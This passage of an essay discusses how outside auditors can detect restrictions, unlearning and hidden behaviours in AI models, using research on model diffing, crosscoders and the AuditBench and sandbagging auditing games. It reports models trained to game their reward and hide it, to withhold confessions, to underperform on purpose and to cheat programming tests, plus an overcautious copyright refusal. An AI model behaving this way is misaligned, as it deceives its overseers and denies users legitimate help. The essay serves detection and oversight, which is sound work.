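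An independent body could adopt the most useful parts of drug labelling without deciding which models go on sale. It could set fixed headings, specify what evidence supports a claim such as "reduced" or "removed", and have auditors check the figures. This would require much more of developers than the short fact sheet a16z favours, but far less than a billion-dollar approval process. The scheme would work best for knowledge and skills, where an auditor can compare a claim with test scores. For an edit like Perplexity's, the auditor could confirm which answers had changed, but should not certify that the new ones were "unbiased".

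## How outsiders can check what was removed

An auditor can check a company's figures only if she has something to test them on. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table lists the main ones and what an auditor could learn about a restriction from each.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can learn about a restriction |
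|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her questions | Whether the product does badly at a task |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Traces that the answers alone may not show |
| White-box | The whole system, including the weights, with the ability to train it further | Whether the knowledge is still there, and which part of the system holds it back |
| Outside-the-box | Training methods, data, code and the developer's own tests | What the developer meant to do |

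An auditor who has only the weights would miss a restriction in a system prompt or a classifier. A copy of the model from before the change is also very useful, but none of these levels of access guarantees that the auditor will get one.

### With answers only

Suppose a security engineer suspects that an update has made a model worse at finding flaws in software. The old version solved 60% of her 200 test tasks, and the new one solves 55%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

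√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 points, as large as the drop itself. Even if the model really is 5 points worse, a test of this size has only about a 17% chance of showing it at the usual 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance, she needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

tasks for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Few customers have 1,530 realistic tasks with known answers.

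Large drops take far fewer questions to detect. By the same formula, it would take about 20 questions per version to confirm the fall from 72% to 30% on the secret exam of Tern Labs, the fictional company. Confirming the side effect on introductory virology, a fall from 74% to 61%, would take about 200.

A rare restriction is difficult to find in another way. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit on Fable 5 affected 0.03% of traffic. The chance that *n* random requests all miss such a limit is 0.9997ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

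n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997 ≈ 10,000

A tester needs to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering the limit at least once, and she probably wouldn't recognise one slightly weakened answer. She would have to send about 5 million random requests to collect 1,530 affected ones. If she knew that the limit covered pretraining pipelines, she could write 1,530 tasks about those instead.

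Unlearning may leave traces in a model's answers on other subjects. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to original and unlearned versions of several models, then trained a small classifier to tell the versions apart. It could do so with over 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the removed knowledge. The study used hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP and general ones from MMLU. It tested two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation, the second of which trains a model away from its original answers on the forget set.

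The classifier was most accurate when it had access to the models' internal activity, which most outsiders don't have. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a Paper Notes summary of the research, gives the results for text alone. On general questions, the classifier identified answers from an RMU-treated Yi-34B with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 54% for the much smaller Zephyr-7B, where guessing would give 50%. At 54%, it would flag about eight more answers in every hundred from the unlearned Zephyr than from the original, but a tester without the original wouldn't know how many flags to expect.

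She would have the same problem with most commercial models. She could train a classifier on open models and try it on a closed one, but according to Paper Notes, classifiers transferred unevenly between models, and one trained on Llama did poorly on others. The classifier also learned only to tell original models from unlearned ones, so it might mistake harmless further training for unlearning. Even a correct result would show only that somebody had used unlearning, not what they had removed.

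Chen and colleagues regard the traces as a risk, because recognising an unlearned model could help someone recover what was removed. The same finding weakens the security argument for keeping unlearning secret, at least with large models. If outsiders can detect it anyway, a developer reveals little by announcing it.

### With a version from before the change

The figure of 1,530 is calculated as if the two scores were unrelated. An auditor who has both versions can give them the same tasks and count only those where the result changes. Suppose 8% of tasks go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, so the score still falls by 5 points. She would need about 340 tasks to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

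Lucky guesses can inflate such a count. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the share of answers that should go from right to wrong by luck alone. On questions with *k* options, if a model's accuracy is *a* before training and *b* afterwards, that share is

F_chance = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

To correct for luck, the formula estimates how many questions the model originally got right by guessing and multiplies that number by the share of questions it now gets wrong. Suppose a model's score on an invented exam of 1,000 four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. If 130 answers went from right to wrong and 30 went from wrong to right, the overall score shows a net loss of 100. The formula attributes 20 of the 130 to luck, leaving about 110 real losses. The correction assumes that a model picks an option at random when it doesn't know the answer.

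An auditor can also look for changes that she hasn't thought to test. *Model diffing* compares the internal activity of two models as they read the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried it on 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training, and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words and also used it as a steering vector, which exaggerated whatever the training had added.

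An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. On a smaller set of models, the method worked about as well when the researchers used the original pretrained model in place of the version just before the narrow training. A developer that publishes only its pretrained model could therefore still give outsiders something to compare against.

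With this method, Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad training, such as the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. The agent also failed when they mixed the narrow training text with an equal amount of unrelated text. The method might catch a late, narrow edit, perhaps including Perplexity's retraining of R1 on censored topics, but it would probably miss a restriction that the developer trained in along with everything else.

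A *crosscoder* learns a common list of concepts from the internal activity of two models and identifies which are shared and which belong to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a modified version to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama. In Qwen, they found a concept that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, while weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer instead of refusing. In Llama, they found a concept for American exceptionalism.

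Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political differences because of the earlier study of forbidden topics by Rager and colleagues, but they also found an unexpected mechanism for refusing requests for copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When they strengthened this mechanism, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is good evidence that diffing can reveal a restriction the tester didn't know to look for.

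However, most of the concepts that the method assigned to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The party concept appeared every time the researchers retrained the crosscoder, but some narrower ones, such as a concept for China's claim to Taiwan, didn't. Crosscoders can also mislead when an auditor compares a model with an earlier version of it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two errors that can make an old concept look new, so an auditor might report a change that never happened. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect subtle changes from further training.

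Auditors may only need to compare the answers of the old and new versions of a model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models in plain words. This simpler method did about as well as one based on internal concepts, and its descriptions were usually more general. A developer worried about theft could therefore let auditors question both versions without handing over the weights.

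### With the weights and the training data

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither.

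This was only one model, and human teams can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble restrictions or political edits. For example, one model withheld information from users who might harm animals, and another quietly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses each time, so the success rates are higher than they would be with one guess. The table gives four of these rates.

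| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The best tool worked without access to the models' weights. Tools that needed the weights helped with some of the easier models, but on average they slightly lowered success with models trained more strongly against confessing. Within that group, the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations were the hardest, and no tool raised success on them by more than 2.1 points.

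The honesty vector did harm because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. Users who believed Claude's confessions of sabotage in November may have made a similar mistake.

Success also varied with the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. On one of the models that was sceptical about AI regulation, it identified that trait in only one of 16 runs, because the trait appeared only when the conversation turned to particular laws. A tool that described the model's internal activity in words raised this to 14 of 16, but two tools that didn't need access to the weights raised it to 15.

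Weak skills are harder to interpret than odd opinions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave auditors five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests, and the other three were harmless. The auditors could read the models' internal activity and spent up to 160 person-hours. They classified one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones, partly because those had strange habits, such as switching languages, that the opposing team had added as distractions.

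In a second round of up to 80 hours, the auditors could also train the models, and they got two right, which is still worse than guessing. But training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both models that were holding back. A skill that returns after one example was almost certainly still in the weights, so this training is a useful check on a claim of erasure, though it is a poor test of intent because it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

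The game had one team of auditors, and all the deliberately weak models came from the same original model. The opposing team tried to fool the auditors, which most developers presumably don't do. But the auditors knew that some models might be deliberately weak and knew which tests to examine, and a customer usually knows neither.

Where a developer has used unlearning, an auditor with the weights can run the retraining test described in the section on hazardous knowledge. She may also be able to check whether the forget set the developer shows her is the one it used. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 258 unlearned models and could tell, with up to 99% accuracy, which items the developers had targeted. The auditor would need candidate items to test, because the method can't generate them.

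### Why an auditor needs the developer's list

Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. One of their models cheated at programming by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool showed the agent investigating it that the model was processing the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. If someone had given the agent a list that mentioned faked solutions, it could have tested the model with a few problems that have no solution.

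A list of what was removed also reduces the amount of testing an auditor has to do. If the developer names the subject, she can check for a 5-point drop with 1,530 tasks for each version of the model. If she has no list and tests 100 subjects, she should expect about five false alarms at the usual significance level, even if nothing has changed. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm to about 5% requires much stronger evidence on each subject, which raises the number of tasks per subject to about 3,640, or 364,000 for each version across all 100 subjects.

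Even an auditor who ran 364,000 tasks couldn't prove that no other restriction exists. The developer might have restricted a subject outside the 100 she tested, a narrow part of one of those, or only requests in Tibetan. If she examines 10,000 random requests and finds no affected answers, she can say with 95% confidence that any restriction affects fewer than about 0.03% of such requests, provided she would have recognised an affected answer. Anthropic gave the same figure for its hidden limit.

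Access to an unrestricted version is the best substitute for a list. The auditor can compare how both versions respond to the same requests, without having to guess in advance which subject was restricted. This comparison would have been especially effective at detecting the hidden limit on Fable 5, because the two versions should have behaved alike on everything else. It works less well for a change made early in training, after which the versions may differ in thousands of harmless ways. Where possible, the auditor should have both the list and the unrestricted version, so that she can start by asking about differences the list doesn't explain.

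An outside tester should sign off only on what she tested. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers set the pass marks in advance. A claim of removal is then ruled out if the model fails a check, and unsupported if a check is missing. The survey also notes that removing information from a model doesn't remove it from the product around it. A chatbot may still retrieve a deleted fact through a search tool or from its saved memory of earlier conversations.

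Under rules like these, Tern's auditor could write that the virology restriction is as Tern described it, and that she tested 40 other subjects and found no drop larger than 5 points. She could not certify Tern's statement that the list covers every deliberate restriction, so Tern alone would have to vouch for that.

### Accidental weaknesses that look deliberate

Drops in test scores that a developer didn't list will often have innocent causes. Some of the losses that Harmon and colleagues measured came from how the models formatted their answers. Models trained on programming sometimes put the answer inside Python code, or gave a number where the test required a letter, and the scoring marked them wrong. Reading a sample of the failed answers is an easy way to catch this.

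If an update made a model worse at answering questions about Chinese history, an auditor might mistake a side effect of ordinary training for a politically motivated edit. Retraining the model to see whether it recovers the facts wouldn't distinguish the two, because it could recover them in either case.

Comparing an update with the developer's earlier ones would help. If ordinary updates move the score on each subject by 2 or 3 points, a 12-point fall in virology alone looks suspicious. But it could still result from a bad batch of training data. An auditor can't determine intent by examining the inside of a model either. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether Alibaba trained the party concept into Qwen on purpose or the model absorbed it from its data.

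A forget set, a training run labelled "reduce cyber", or a message asking for softer answers about a government would show intent if found in the developer's records. If an auditor saw all the records and found nothing of this kind, an accident would be more likely. Outside-the-box access is therefore important for investigating restrictions, although much of it consists of ordinary office documents.

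### Giving auditors access safely

According to Casper and colleagues, outside audits of leading commercial models had mostly relied on black-box access, sometimes with limited documents such as model cards. Developers legitimately worry that stolen weights could give a rival or a criminal the unrestricted model, but auditors can test the weights without taking a copy. A developer can let them run any test through an interface that prevents copying, or invite them to work in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks. Companies have also resisted on principle. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

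Some auditors think a system's outputs are enough for an audit. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a mathbabe post by someone whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, attributes the argument for more access to academics writing about work that mostly takes place outside universities. Outputs may be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a hiring program rejects more women than men, if the auditor chooses the test applications well. They are also enough to confirm that a classifier blocks what the developer says it blocks. When the developer has changed the weights, outputs can show that a model fails but seldom why. *Seamless Deception* (2026), on models that conceal what they know, calls for auditors to receive the weights.

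Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state in every audit what access they had. Otherwise, when an audit finds nothing, readers can't tell whether the auditor searched the training records or only asked the model questions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the evaluation group that tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, has had unusually deep access to a leading developer. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

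Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report changed METR's mind about the company's safeguards and led METR to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the safeguards and had no way to notice the mistake.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, had a similar gap. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR was evidently free to disagree with Anthropic, since it stated publicly that the company's August risk report had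 understated the acceleration.

The same arrangement would work well for checking restrictions, though neither review covered what Anthropic had removed from its models. METR could compare Fable 5.2 with and without the limit on AI research, publish the difference in scores, and keep the tasks secret. As it did in October, METR would need to tell readers whether any of the withheld material contradicted its published findings.

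METR's review depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR was not paid for its summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card, so it had one less reason to please the company. But it needs Anthropic's permission to see internal evidence, and a reviewer that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. METR's October verdict suggests it resisted that pressure. Other reviewers might not, particularly if the developer is their main client.

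### The auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditing is about to become more common. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline is part of carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September. The list does not include Perplexity or any Chinese developer.

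AI companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors. A company can then look for a firm that asks few questions, and a firm that finds too much may lose the contract. The EU's yearly audits of large online platforms have a similar weakness, because the platforms also pay their auditors. One remedy would be for companies to pay into a common fund that covers the auditors' fees, with an independent body assigning the auditors and setting the fees. A simpler remedy would be to make a company explain publicly why it had replaced its auditor.

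Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore sign contracts before anyone has settled which standards the auditors should apply, and a contract that covers only questions and answers would be hard to widen later.

The auditor's right to publish may matter more than the fee. If the company owns the report, it can release a favourable summary and withhold the rest. A contract could instead let the auditor publish her conclusions in her own words, and let the company black out details only for stated reasons, such as security or trade secrets. She should also be free to tell readers when the blacked-out parts would make them think worse of the company.

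None of this guarantees that the auditors will look at restrictions. The accord is about safety, and auditors may reasonably focus on theft of the weights or loss of control. Asking each company for a signed list of what it has deliberately limited, and for the earlier version of one model to test the list against, would add little to the cost.
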